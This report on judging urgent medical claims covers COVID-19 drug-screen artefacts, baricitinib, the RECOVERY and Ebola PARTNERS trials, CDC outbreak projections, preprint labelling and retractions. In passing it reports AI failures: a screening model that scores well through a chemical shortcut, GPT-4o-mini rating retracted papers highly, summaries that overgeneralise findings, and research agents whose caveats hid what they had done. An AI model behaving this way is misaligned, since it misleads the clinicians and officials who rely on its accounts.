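The team tested 23 drugs of this kind, including hydroxychloroquine, the antibiotic azithromycin and the heart drug amiodarone. The more phospholipidosis a drug caused, the better it worked against the virus. Drugs that acted on the same targets without causing phospholipidosis had no antiviral effect. In infected mice, four of the drugs that caused phospholipidosis did little to reduce the virus in the lungs, while remdesivir reduced it sharply.

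The many seemingly separate discoveries were therefore largely one side effect, at doses too high to be useful in patients. A chemist can spot the risky structure from a drug's formula in minutes, and testing for the side effect with a fluorescent dye takes about a day. A drug that fails the test may still work in some other way, so a failure is a reason to ask for better evidence before starting a trial.

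An AI model trained on cell screens full of these drugs can score well by picking greasy, charged molecules. This would be a shortcut, like the lettering on the X-rays, and testing the model's choices in the same kind of cells would not expose it.

### Baricitinib

The best-known AI success of the pandemic is baricitinib, a pill that regulators had already approved for rheumatoid arthritis. Researchers at BenevolentAI, a London company, proposed it for COVID-19 in *Baricitinib as potential treatment for 2019-nCoV acute respiratory disease* (Richardson et al., letter in *The Lancet*, February 4, 2020).

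They used the company's knowledge graph to look for approved drugs that might keep the virus out of lung cells. One target was AAK1, a human protein that helps cells take in material from outside, including some viruses. The graph contained 378 drugs and compounds that inhibit AAK1. Of these, 47 were approved for medical use, and six inhibited it strongly. Several of the six were cancer drugs with serious side effects. Baricitinib was safer, and an ordinary dose seemed likely to inhibit AAK1. The drug also calms the immune system by blocking proteins called Janus kinases, and in their letter they suggested that it might reduce both infection and inflammation.

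People made many of these choices. *Expert-Augmented Computational Drug Repurposing Identified Baricitinib as a Treatment for COVID-19*, the company's own later account, describes specialists steering the search and judging its results.

Laboratory work that year confirmed that baricitinib attaches to AAK1 and that it reduced infection in clusters of human liver cells. In the macaque study by Hoang and colleagues, treated animals had less inflammation in their lungs but no less virus, which counts against the antiviral theory. The study included only a handful of animals, so a small antiviral effect remains possible, but the benefit that doctors later saw in patients probably came mainly from calming the immune system.

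Three large randomised trials then tested the drug in hospital patients. The table counts deaths within 28 days.

| Trial | Deaths with baricitinib | Deaths without it | Fewer deaths per 1,000 treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTT-2 (May to July 2020) | 24 of 515 (5%) | 37 of 518 (7%) | 25 |
| COV-BARRIER (June 2020 to January 2021) | 62 of 764 (8%) | 100 of 761 (13%) | 50 |
| RECOVERY (February to December 2021) | 514 of 4,148 (12%) | 546 of 4,008 (14%) | 12 |

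In ACTT-2, a US government trial, every patient received remdesivir. Those who also took baricitinib recovered in a median of seven days, compared with eight for the others. The difference in deaths could have been due to chance. The FDA authorised the combination for emergency use in November 2020.

The manufacturer Eli Lilly's trial, COV-BARRIER, missed its main goal, finding no clear difference in how many patients got worse. It did find 43% fewer deaths, but such a striking result on one of several secondary outcomes calls for some caution.

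RECOVERY's main outcome was death, and it had five times as many patients. It found 13% fewer deaths after adjusting for age, with an uncertainty range from 1% to 23%. Without this adjustment, the difference could have been due to chance. About 95% of the patients were also taking a corticosteroid such as dexamethasone, which left less inflammation for baricitinib to treat. When the RECOVERY team combined its result with eight earlier trials, deaths were 20% lower (range 11% to 28%), which is strong evidence that the drug saves lives.

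The AI system helped experts find a safe, available candidate within weeks of the outbreak. This may well have brought the first trial forward, although doctors were already interested in other drugs that block Janus kinases and might have reached baricitinib without the system. The trials established that baricitinib worked, measured how well, and showed that it still helped patients who were taking steroids. RECOVERY announced its result in March 2022, 25 months after the letter.

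Baricitinib is also a poor guide to how often AI predictions succeed, because people remember it for having worked. Hundreds of other computational predictions never reached a trial.

### Why RECOVERY got answers quickly

RECOVERY is a platform trial, a randomised trial in which researchers can add and drop treatments under one standing protocol. Peter Horby and Martin Landray of the University of Oxford led it. The first patient joined on March 19, 2020, nine days after the team drafted the protocol. The team reported results for hydroxychloroquine 78 days after the first patient joined, and for dexamethasone 89 days after.

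The trial added little work for busy hospitals. Almost any patient in hospital with suspected or confirmed COVID-19 could join unless the doctor thought a treatment would be dangerous for them. Ordinary ward staff entered a few details on a website, which assigned the treatment at random. They later filled in one short form, and much of the remaining data came from existing National Health Service records. Doctors and patients knew which treatment was being given. This could have biased judgements such as how breathless someone felt, but it could hardly have biased a count of deaths.

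By mid-June, more than 11,500 patients had joined the trial at about 175 hospitals. One protocol covered all the drugs, so none needed its own organisation, ethics application or comparison group.

| Treatment and patients | Deaths with the drug | Deaths with usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Hydroxychloroquine, all patients | 421 of 1,561 (27%) | 790 of 3,155 (25%) |
| Dexamethasone, all patients | 482 of 2,104 (23%) | 1,110 of 4,321 (26%) |
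| – on a ventilator | 95 of 324 (29%) | 283 of 683 (41%) |
| – on oxygen but not a ventilator | 298 of 1,279 (23%) | 682 of 2,604 (26%) |
| – not on oxygen | 89 of 501 (18%) | 145 of 1,034 (14%) |

Dexamethasone saved about one life for every eight patients on ventilators who received it, but it did not help patients who needed no oxygen and may have harmed them. If the trial had reported only the overall figure, doctors would have given the drug to those patients too.

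A large trial measures a treatment's effect much more precisely than a small one. Across all patients, dexamethasone prevented about 3 deaths per 100 people treated, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1 to 5. In a trial of 200 patients with the same death rates, the range would have run from about 15 fewer deaths per 100 to 9 more, so the trial could have shown a large benefit, serious harm or no effect by chance.

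Most COVID-19 trials were closer to that size. Bugin and Woodcock of the FDA examined 2,895 trial arms (the groups of patients assigned to each treatment) and judged that only about 5% were in randomised trials large enough to give a useful answer. For hydroxychloroquine, Axfors and colleagues (2021) pooled 26 randomised trials with 10,012 patients. RECOVERY supplied 4,716 of the patients, and the other 25 trials averaged about 210 each.

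Hydroxychloroquine showed no benefit at a high dose in RECOVERY or at a lower dose in ORCHID, an American trial with 479 patients. RECOVERY's critics had reasonably objected that its high dose might have hidden a benefit from a lower one.

The method depends on its setting. Britain had one health service, linked records and a large number of patients at once. In a poorer country with an armed conflict, a trial team has to provide much of this itself.

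### Choosing candidates for Bundibugyo

The 2026 Ebola outbreak put researchers in that position. No vaccine or drug was approved for the Bundibugyo virus, and AI had helped design some of the first candidates to attract attention.

On May 26, eleven days after Congo declared the outbreak, the non-profit Southwest Research Institute in Texas (SwRI, 2026) announced more than 20 compounds that might work against the virus. They are relatives of M7, a molecule that had stopped the Zaire type of Ebola in the laboratory but lacked the properties needed for a manufactured drug. SwRI looked for more stable versions using a docking program and a language model that wrote new molecules as strings of text. The team favoured compounds it could make quickly from American ingredients and chose 18 new ones to synthesise.

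None of the 18 compounds had yet been tested against the virus. According to San Antonio Report, researchers plan to test them first for safety in cells and mice. Those that pass will be tested against the live virus in a maximum-security laboratory, and perhaps in guinea pigs or primates. Olena Shtanko, the virologist in charge, warned that finding a non-toxic compound was "not guaranteed", and it was unclear whether any could be ready in time for this outbreak.

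The compounds act on machinery inside human cells that the virus uses, so they might work against several related viruses. The first cell results will need particular care, because a compound that alters the cell can reduce a virus in a dish through a general disturbance such as phospholipidosis. Checking for that would take the team about a day.

The drugs that reached patients came through a more ordinary process. WHO's advisers on treatments met on May 20 and 26 and considered published papers, data from the manufacturers and advice from academic institutions, according to *Scientists prioritize experimental therapies for Bundibugyo Ebola trials*, from the Ugandan site HEJNU. The article does not list AI predictions among the evidence. ANRS MIE's *Emergency Scientific Consultation on the Bundibugyo Ebola Virus Outbreak* (2026), the record of a May 22 meeting that the French research agency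 helped organise, gives more of the laboratory results.

| Candidate | Main evidence in May | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| MBP134, a pair of antibodies | Protected monkeys from Bundibugyo; worked even when started a week after infection | No trial had shown that it helps patients |
| Maftivimab, a single antibody | Blocked the virus in the laboratory; part of a mixture that works against the Zaire type | No evidence from patients with Bundibugyo |
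| Remdesivir | Active against Bundibugyo in cells; well-known side effects | Did poorly against the Zaire type in PALM |
| Obeldesivir, a pill that turns into the same active substance as remdesivir | Protected monkeys from related viruses when started a day after infection | No trial had tested it in people exposed to Bundibugyo |

According to WHO (2026), the advisers prioritised the first three for treating patients and obeldesivir for people who had been exposed but were not yet ill. They also wanted trials to combine remdesivir with an antibody, because the two kinds of drug had reinforced each other's effects in animals infected with related viruses.

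NPR's *There's no treatment designed for the Ebola strain ravaging DRC* (2026) explains that scientists isolated both antibodies in MBP134 from a survivor of the 2014 to 2016 West African epidemic. Like the other three candidates, MBP134 already existed when the outbreak began, and people had taken it or a closely related product. An AI-designed molecule announced in May could not match that head start, however good its design.

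WHO (2026) said in its May 28 announcement that all the candidates, including vaccines, should be used only within clinical trials. This case falls in the row of the earlier table for sorting urgent claims where either acting on a false claim or delaying a true one could lead to many deaths.

### The treatment trial

The treatment trial, PARTNERS, follows much the same plan as RECOVERY, and Horby is one of its leaders. Its public register entry, ISRCTN's *PARTNERS trial* (2024), dates from October 2024, during a Marburg virus outbreak in Rwanda. The protocol covers Ebola, Marburg and related viruses, so in 2026 the team could adapt it to Bundibugyo instead of starting again. Patients of any age can join if they are in a treatment unit and have tested positive, unless their medical history makes taking part too dangerous. The main outcome is death within 28 days.

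Even so, the first patient joined only on July 2, 48 days after Congo declared the outbreak. The Congolese regulator had approved the trial on June 15. The table shows enrolment in PARTNERS and in EBO-PEP, the trial of obeldesivir in people exposed to the virus.

| Date in 2026 | Patients in PARTNERS | Contacts in EBO-PEP |
|---|---|---|
| July 2 | First patient | |
| July 14 | | First participant |
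| August | More than 50 | More than 25 |
| Early October | | More than 250 |
| November 30 | More than 1,000 | More than 800 |

The August figures come from CIDRAP's *Despite quick rollout of trials, Ebola outbreak outpaces response efforts* and UN News (2026). A WHO official said that month that the trials had started faster than in past Ebola outbreaks. Their early pace was still slow for an outbreak that had already sickened 3,895 people. Attackers had targeted health centres, and NPR reported that WHO would not say where the first clinic was.

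PARTNERS assigns each patient to one of four equal groups, who receive the antibody MBP134, remdesivir, both, or neither. Everyone gets supportive care such as fluids. This factorial design lets researchers include every patient in two comparisons. With 1,000 patients, they can compare the 500 who got MBP134 with the 500 who didn't, and do the same for remdesivir. Two separate trials of that size would need 2,000 patients. The reduction in patients relies on each drug working about as well with the other as without it.

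The trial started without maftivimab. Its maker, Regeneron, sells it only in a mixture of three antibodies, and WHO wanted to test it alone, according to pharmaphorum's *Trial of Bundibugyo Ebola drugs starts in DRC*. Because this is a platform trial, the researchers can add maftivimab later.

On November 30, Channel Africa's *Ebola Bundibugyo treatment, prevention trials could deliver results in three weeks* (2026), relaying a Reuters report, gave the latest early death rate among PARTNERS patients as 21%, compared with about 50% across the outbreak. This difference does not show that the drugs work, because the 21% includes the patients who received neither drug. Very different results in the treated and untreated groups could produce the same combined rate.

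| Group | Deaths if neither drug works | Deaths if the antibody halves them |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive care only | 21% | 28% |
| Remdesivir | 21% | 28% |
| MBP134 | 21% | 14% |
| Both drugs | 21% | 14% |
| All patients | 21% | 21% |

People who join a trial have also lived long enough to reach a treatment centre, while the outbreak's total includes many who died before reaching one. The outbreak's death rate has changed over time. On July 2, the University of Oxford (2026) reported nearly 440 deaths among more than 1,400 patients, or about 31%. By the end of November, there had been over 6,000 deaths among 12,200 infections, or about 50%. The rate could rise without the virus becoming more deadly, because in a fast-growing outbreak many of the people counted as cases were infected too recently to have died.

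Only a comparison between the randomised groups can establish whether the drugs work. Independent monitors were preparing to make that comparison in December, to see whether the results were clear enough to release before Christmas. A release on December 21 would have to leave out the 28-day outcome of anyone who joined after November 23, so the first figures may be interim ones that change slightly later. The drugs may still work even if the monitors find no clear answer. With 500 patients in each group and about 21% dying, the difference in death rates would be uncertain by around 5 percentage points either way. A trial of that size is large enough to detect a drug that halves deaths but could miss one with an effect as modest as dexamethasone's.

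### Protecting people who have been exposed

The EBO-PEP trial enrols people who had direct contact with a confirmed case within the past five days and have no symptoms. Half receive a placebo, according to ABC News' *Inside the study for a remedy to fight Congo's deadliest Ebola outbreak* (2026). In May the organisers were unsure whether communities would accept a placebo. They considered only observing people who took the drug if a randomised trial took too long to start. That would have made the result much harder to interpret, because most contacts never fall ill, even without treatment.

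Staff visit each participant every day for 21 days. Doctors told the Associated Press, which wrote the ABC story, that people who live far away are hard to recruit and that some participants are too distressed to continue when a relative dies. The trial at first took only adults and children over 12, but by the end of November it also offered remdesivir to smaller children and pregnant women.

Whether the target of nearly 1,000 participants is enough depends on how many of them become ill. Suppose 25 of the 500 people on placebo (5%) develop Ebola. If obeldesivir prevents four in five cases, only 5 people in the treated group will fall ill, and the benefit will be obvious. If it prevents half, 12 or 13 will fall ill, and the result will be close to what chance could produce.

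Manufacturers began preparing before the trial result was known. According to allAfrica (2026), Gilead, which makes obeldesivir, granted royalty-free licences in November to three companies that could supply 127 countries if the evidence supports the drug and regulators approve it. If the trial fails, these preparations will have cost some money but exposed no patients to a useless drug.

### Vaccines

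The only licensed single-dose Ebola vaccine, Ervebo, targets the Zaire type. In an experiment presented at the May 22 meeting, three of four vaccinated monkeys survived Bundibugyo, compared with one of four unvaccinated ones. If the vaccine had no effect and four of the eight monkeys would have survived anyway, chance would produce a result at least that good about a quarter of the time. WHO's advisers called the evidence for cross-protection inconclusive and recommended using Ervebo only in research.

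They kept that principle but changed their assessment after new experiments in monkeys and ferrets. On July 31 they recommended that Ervebo go straight into a large Phase 3 study, according to WHO (2026). Skipping the middle stage was reasonable because the vaccine's safety was already well known. By early October, Congo was vaccinating health workers with Ervebo while researchers were still studying whether it prevented illness. A fall in infections among those workers would not prove that it did, because protective equipment and training may have improved at the same time.

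Vaccines designed for Bundibugyo took longer, even with a head start. ChAdOx1 Bundibugyo uses the same carrier virus as the Oxford–AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine, with instructions for a different protein. IPPS's *Ebola (Bundibugyo) Day 75* reports that the Serum Institute of India made 620,000 doses within two weeks, before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. The first volunteers joined a trial on July 20. According to Gavi's *The world's first Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine has entered human trials*, the trial tests safety and immune response in only 50 healthy adults. It therefore cannot show whether the vaccine prevents Ebola.

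That requires giving a vaccine to people at risk. On November 4, experts convened by WHO recommended adding two Bundibugyo-specific vaccines to Tumaini, a trial already under way in Congo. WHO's *Two new candidate vaccines to join Ebola trial as treatment research advances* (2026) describes this as the first test of such vaccines during an outbreak. Reuters expected the vaccine trials to produce results in 2027.

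## Reporting, correcting and withdrawing a claim

Researchers and officials often have to publish a claim before a trial has finished recruiting or anyone has rerun the analysis. Readers need to know how far the checking has got. If the claim turns out to be wrong, somebody has to reach the people who acted on it, which often didn't happen during COVID-19.

### What to publish with an unfinished claim

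A notice should tell readers which checks are finished, which are not, what result would overturn the claim and when its authors will look at it again. If an AI system had run the statin analysis, the hospital's notice might read:

> **Statins and pneumonia: early finding, March 3.** Among 2,000 pneumonia patients at our hospital, 8% of those already taking statins died, compared with 16% of the others, but we don't know whether statins caused the difference. The records office confirmed that we treated these patients, and an outside statistician reran the AI-written analysis from the raw records. No specialist outside our team has reviewed the study, and nobody has repeated it elsewhere or run a randomised trial. We will withdraw the claim if the difference disappears when we compare patients who were equally ill on arrival. For now, we advise against starting statins for pneumonia outside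 a trial, but patients who already take them should continue. We will review the claim again on March 17 and post the outcome here even if nothing has changed.

The main caveat is in the same sentence as the figures because people will copy that sentence and leave out the rest. The condition for withdrawal specifies one result, which makes it harder for the authors to explain that result away later. Without a review date, someone who found the notice in June could not tell whether the claim had been reviewed and upheld or forgotten.

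More caveats do not always make a notice clearer. David Africa complained that the AI research agents added caveats that obscured what they had done. A sentence such as "all studies have limitations" would add nothing to a notice.

### The CDC's Ebola scenarios

On June 5, 2026, three weeks after Congo and Uganda declared the Bundibugyo outbreak, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published projections of how large it could become. The modelers did not know how many people had already died. As of May 24, Congo had reported 10 confirmed deaths and 223 suspected ones, so *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus* (Mooring, Koval and colleagues, 2026) gives separate projections assuming 50, 100 and 200 deaths.

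Each simulated outbreak started with one infected person, who infected a random number of others, and they infected others in turn. For each assumed death toll, the team kept 500 simulations that had reached that toll by May 24. The team then continued these simulations to August 22 with different shares of patients isolated. The model assumed that isolated patients infected nobody. The table gives the results for 50 deaths.

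| Patients isolated | Chance of at least 20,000 cases | Chance of at least 4,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 65% | 69% |
| 50% | 17% | 22% |
| 70% | 1% | 3% |

Isolation makes such a difference because, without it, each patient in the model would infect about 2.5 others. By the simplest calculation, the outbreak still grows if half of the patients are isolated, because each patient then infects 1.25 others on average, but it shrinks if 70% are isolated, which lowers the average to 0.75.

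Mooring and colleagues list five limitations and explain which ones matter. For example, their model left out people's own efforts to avoid the sick, which could make the outbreak smaller, and relapses, which were unlikely to matter within three months. They say that reliable counts of cases and deaths over time would improve the estimates most, but they set no date for new projections.

The abstract, which is all many readers would have seen, was less careful than the report itself. It gave the 65% chance in the first row, and a 5% chance of at least 10,000 cases with 70% isolation, without mentioning that both figures assumed 50 deaths. If 200 people had died, the 5% chance rose to 42%. That many deaths was a realistic possibility, since 223 suspected deaths were already on record.

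Each projection assumed that a particular share of patients would enter isolation. Judging whether the model was right would therefore require an estimate of the actual share, as well as the eventual number of cases.

### How the news labelled preprints

Many people first learn of a new claim from the news. According to *Open science saves lives*, news outlets mentioned 24% of a sample of 4,629 COVID-19 preprints on medRxiv and 37% of 1,208 on bioRxiv.

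For *Communicating Scientific Uncertainty in an Age of COVID-19* (2021), Fleerackers, Riedlinger and colleagues examined 457 stories about preprints that 15 online outlets published in the first months of the pandemic. A little over half of the stories identified the research as a preprint, unreviewed or preliminary, according to *News media outlets vary widely in how they cover preprint studies* (The Journalist's Resource). Medscape and Wired did this consistently, but *The New York Times* and The Conversation did it in fewer than half of their stories. More than 90% of the stories linked to a preprint, so readers could usually learn the research's status by following the link.

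The study covered only the most cited preprints, at a time when many reporters were new to the subject. John Inglis, a co-founder of medRxiv, told The Journalist's Resource that coverage later improved. *Reporting preprints in the media during the COVID-19 pandemic* found that South African online news gave no sign in 59% of cases that the findings were provisional, and said so clearly in only 5%.

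### Whether labels change readers' trust

The word "preprint" means little to most people. Fleerackers, Ratcliff and colleagues (2024), in *Public understanding of preprints*, asked Americans what they thought it meant. About 28% of students and 10% of the general public gave an answer that was at least partly right. One person thought it meant research that was "preliminary but generally agreed upon". Some participants had just read a news story that explained the term, and this helped the students but not the general public.

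Wingen, Berkessel and Dohle (2022), in *Caution, Preprint!*, asked people to rate the credibility of five psychology and social science findings from *Nature* or *Science*, but told some participants that the findings came from preprints. German participants who received no further explanation rated the supposed preprints 4.09 out of 7 and the peer-reviewed articles 4.24, a difference that could have been due to chance.

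In a later American experiment, the team also told participants that preprints are not peer reviewed. The average rating was 4.65 for peer-reviewed articles and 4.42 for preprints. Adding an explanation of peer review lowered the preprint ratings to between 4.31 and 4.39, a further drop that could have been due to chance. Ordinary readers may react less than these participants, because the team excluded people who repeatedly failed questions about what they had just read.

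Results differed for news stories. Wicke, Ratcliff and colleagues (2025), in *Preprints in COVID-19 news coverage*, showed 837 students and 431 other adults a story about COVID-19 booster vaccines. Some versions called the study a preprint that outside experts had not yet evaluated. Students who read this description rated the science as less certain. The other adults did not, but they rated it as less certain when the story used words such as "may" and "could". Neither the label nor the cautious wording clearly affected trust in the scientists or willingness to have a booster.

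Ratcliff, Fleerackers and colleagues (2025), in *Using Preprint Sources in Science News*, also found that the label had no overall effect on credibility, and that readers who noticed it found the news more credible. Journalists therefore have little reason to fear that an honest label will reduce their readers' trust.

Expressing doubt about the finding itself may carry more risk. The University of Georgia's *What is a preprint?* describes an earlier experiment with 415 people in which some stories presented a result about vaccine side effects tentatively. Wicke and colleagues report that readers of these stories reacted more negatively to both the article and the vaccine. That reaction is harmful if the vaccine works, but hiding the doubt would do more harm if the result later changed.

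A label saying whether a study has been peer reviewed is only a rough guide to its reliability. The Surgisphere papers had passed peer review, while most preprints of completed COVID-19 trials kept their conclusions when journals published them. A journalist can help readers more by naming the most important missing check, such as testing a model on patients at another hospital.

### When a retraction doesn't reach readers

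Guidelines from the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, say a retraction notice should link to the paper, be free to read, and state why the paper is being retracted and by whom. Frampton, Woods and Scott (2021), in *Inconsistent and incomplete retraction of published research*, checked how well this worked for 46 COVID-19 papers retracted or withdrawn by December 2020.

| Reason given | Papers |
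|---|---|
| None | 15 |
| Misconduct or failure to follow research or publishing rules | 10 |
| To update the paper | 9 |
| Duplicate publication or plagiarism | 7 |
| Errors in data or analysis | 4 |
| Other | 1 |

The reason for a retraction matters because the retracted finding may still be right. In four cases, journals had accidentally published the same paper twice. One team withdrew a whole case report because they had wrongly called it the first to describe the death of a pregnant woman with COVID-19. Without a stated reason, a doctor cannot tell whether a paper was retracted for a mistake like these or because its patients were invented. Journals gave no reason for 12 of their 31 retractions, and preprint servers gave none for 3 of their 15.

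For 20 of the 46 papers, Frampton and colleagues could not tell how long the retraction took. They found 27 of the papers (59%) still online somewhere with no mark of retraction, 15 of them in full. The unmarked copies were mostly on preprint servers and ResearchGate. At least 60 websites still carried the full text of a paper that linked COVID-19 to 5G phone networks.

Databases have the same problem. In *Consistency and Completeness of Retractions in Public Health Research on COVID-19*, Bakker, Reardon and colleagues looked up retracted public health papers in 11 places, including PubMed, publishers' websites and ResearchGate. Only 41% of the records for COVID-19 papers and 48% of those for other papers were marked as retracted. The problem therefore isn't limited to emergencies, and an unmarked record in one database is weak evidence that a paper hasn't been retracted.

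Other researchers kept using the retracted work. Monash Lens reports that an investigation led by the epidemiologist Gideon Meyerowitz-Katz found 2,697 citations of 212 retracted COVID-19 papers. The median paper had seven citations, and three notorious papers accounted for most of the total. Some of the citations were made before the retraction. But about a quarter of the papers reported findings relevant to patient care. Of the citations of those papers, 80% appeared after the retraction and almost 90% did not mention it.

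### How AI keeps a withdrawn claim in circulation

In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) chose 217 papers that had attracted wide attention online. About 70% had a retraction or withdrawal notice, and most of the others had corrections or published concerns. In September 2024 the team asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to rate the quality of each paper's research 30 times, using only the title and abstract. None of the resulting 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 73% of the papers had an average score between 3 ("internationally excellent") and 4 ("world leading").

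The model's age explains little of this result, since only eight of the papers first attracted serious concern after its training data ended. The model may instead fail to recall retraction notices from its training, though it can use one included in its input. For two papers, the team accidentally submitted the retraction notice instead of the abstract, and the average scores were 1.01 and 1.13. These low scores fit this explanation, but they are weak evidence because the notices contained no research to rate.

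The team then took 61 claims from retracted papers and asked the model ten times whether each was true. About two-thirds of the answers were at least partly positive, and only 1% called the claim false. The model endorsed a claim about the earliest known cheetah, although the fossil was forged and the paper had been retracted in 2012. Some of the other claims may still be true despite the retractions. The model's answers were more cautious about public health, and three of the five claims that they questioned every time concerned COVID-19.

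Newer systems can search the web, so they can find retraction notices that were missing from their training data, but they can also find unmarked copies of retracted papers. *MIT Technology Review* reported in 2025 that several AI research tools with search had cited retracted papers without mentioning the retractions, and that one of them, Consensus, cited fewer after its makers added retraction data. A ministry that uses such a tool could have software check each paper against the Retraction Watch database before the model reads it. This takes seconds per paper but finds only retractions that the database already lists.

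AI can also overstate a study that nobody has withdrawn. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee, 2025) compared nearly 5,000 AI summaries with the original texts. The models often generalised results beyond the people studied, for example by changing "was effective" in certain patients to "is effective". The odds of this were nearly five times as high as in summaries by human experts, and asking the models to be accurate did not solve the problem. Current models may do better. A reader can check a summary in a few minutes by looking in the original for who took part, how many there were and what limitations it lists.

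When somebody pastes a summary into a briefing, the summary may no longer name its source. If it doesn't and the paper is later retracted, the briefing has no citation to mark as retracted, and a search for the paper's title will not find the briefing.

### A correction made in two days

On May 13, 2026, WHO reported 11 cases in the hantavirus outbreak on the MV Hondius. It labelled one "inconclusive" because one laboratory had found the virus in an American passenger and another had not, and said the passenger was being retested. The new test was negative. On May 15, a WHO official, Maria Van Kerkhove, announced that the total had fallen from 11 to 10 and explained why, according to AAP's *WHO revises down global hantavirus cases after US test*. WHO repeated the correction in its next full report on May 27, although three new cases had by then raised the total to 13.

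WHO had made the correction easier by publishing the doubt first, along with the test that would resolve it. It was also responsible for the official count, so no committee had to decide who should act. Still, reporting ten cases and one inconclusive result would have been clearer, because headlines gave the total without the caveat. According to Ars Technica's *US hantavirus case was false positive* (2026), US officials had called the result "mildly positive", a phrase that made it sound more certain than it was.

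Some precautions can continue after a case is removed from the count. When WHO reclassified an earlier suspected case after negative tests, health workers kept monitoring that person until the incubation period ended.

A single test result is much easier to correct than a drug study. The laboratory could repeat the test within days, and few decisions depended on whether the total was 10 or 11.

### Reaching the people who relied on a claim

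Anyone who publishes an urgent claim should keep a list, from the outset, of the hospitals, officials and journalists who received it, and let other readers sign up for updates. The FDA could not have contacted every hospital that used its hydroxychloroquine, because it did not know how many courses of the drug had reached them.

If a serious doubt arises, the authors or publisher can take these steps:

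1. **Post a warning the same day.** An investigation may take weeks, and readers can pause a decision in the meantime. Both Surgisphere journals warned readers two days before they retracted the papers.
2. **Mark every copy.** If the investigation confirms the fault, put "Withdrawn" in the title, in the abstract and on each page of the file, so that the mark survives when people or software copy only part of it. Keep the original readable and state exactly what was wrong.
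3. **Contact those who could harm patients first.** That means hospitals giving the treatment, then trials and guideline groups. Tell them what they should do now, since stopping a drug suddenly can also be dangerous. Doctors may then need to tell their patients.
4. **Trace the indirect users.** Google Scholar's "cited by" list, which Meyerowitz-Katz's team used, finds many of the papers. Searching for the claim's distinctive figures may find briefings and AI summaries that don't name the source.
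5. **Recalculate whatever used the data.** Anyone who pooled the study with others should remove it and publish the new result beside the old one.
6. **Ask for a reply.** Record who has changed their advice, and contact the others again on a fixed date.

Suppose 40 papers cite the withdrawn statin study. Of these, 37 mention it only in passing, and three are reviews that include its death rates. A standard email to their authors is enough for the 37. Each review could affect thousands of patients, so somebody should telephone its authors that day and ask which guidelines use it.

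The guideline groups and health ministries that use those reviews should also hear about the fault directly, with the recalculated result if it is ready, so they can change their advice without waiting for a journal to publish a correction.
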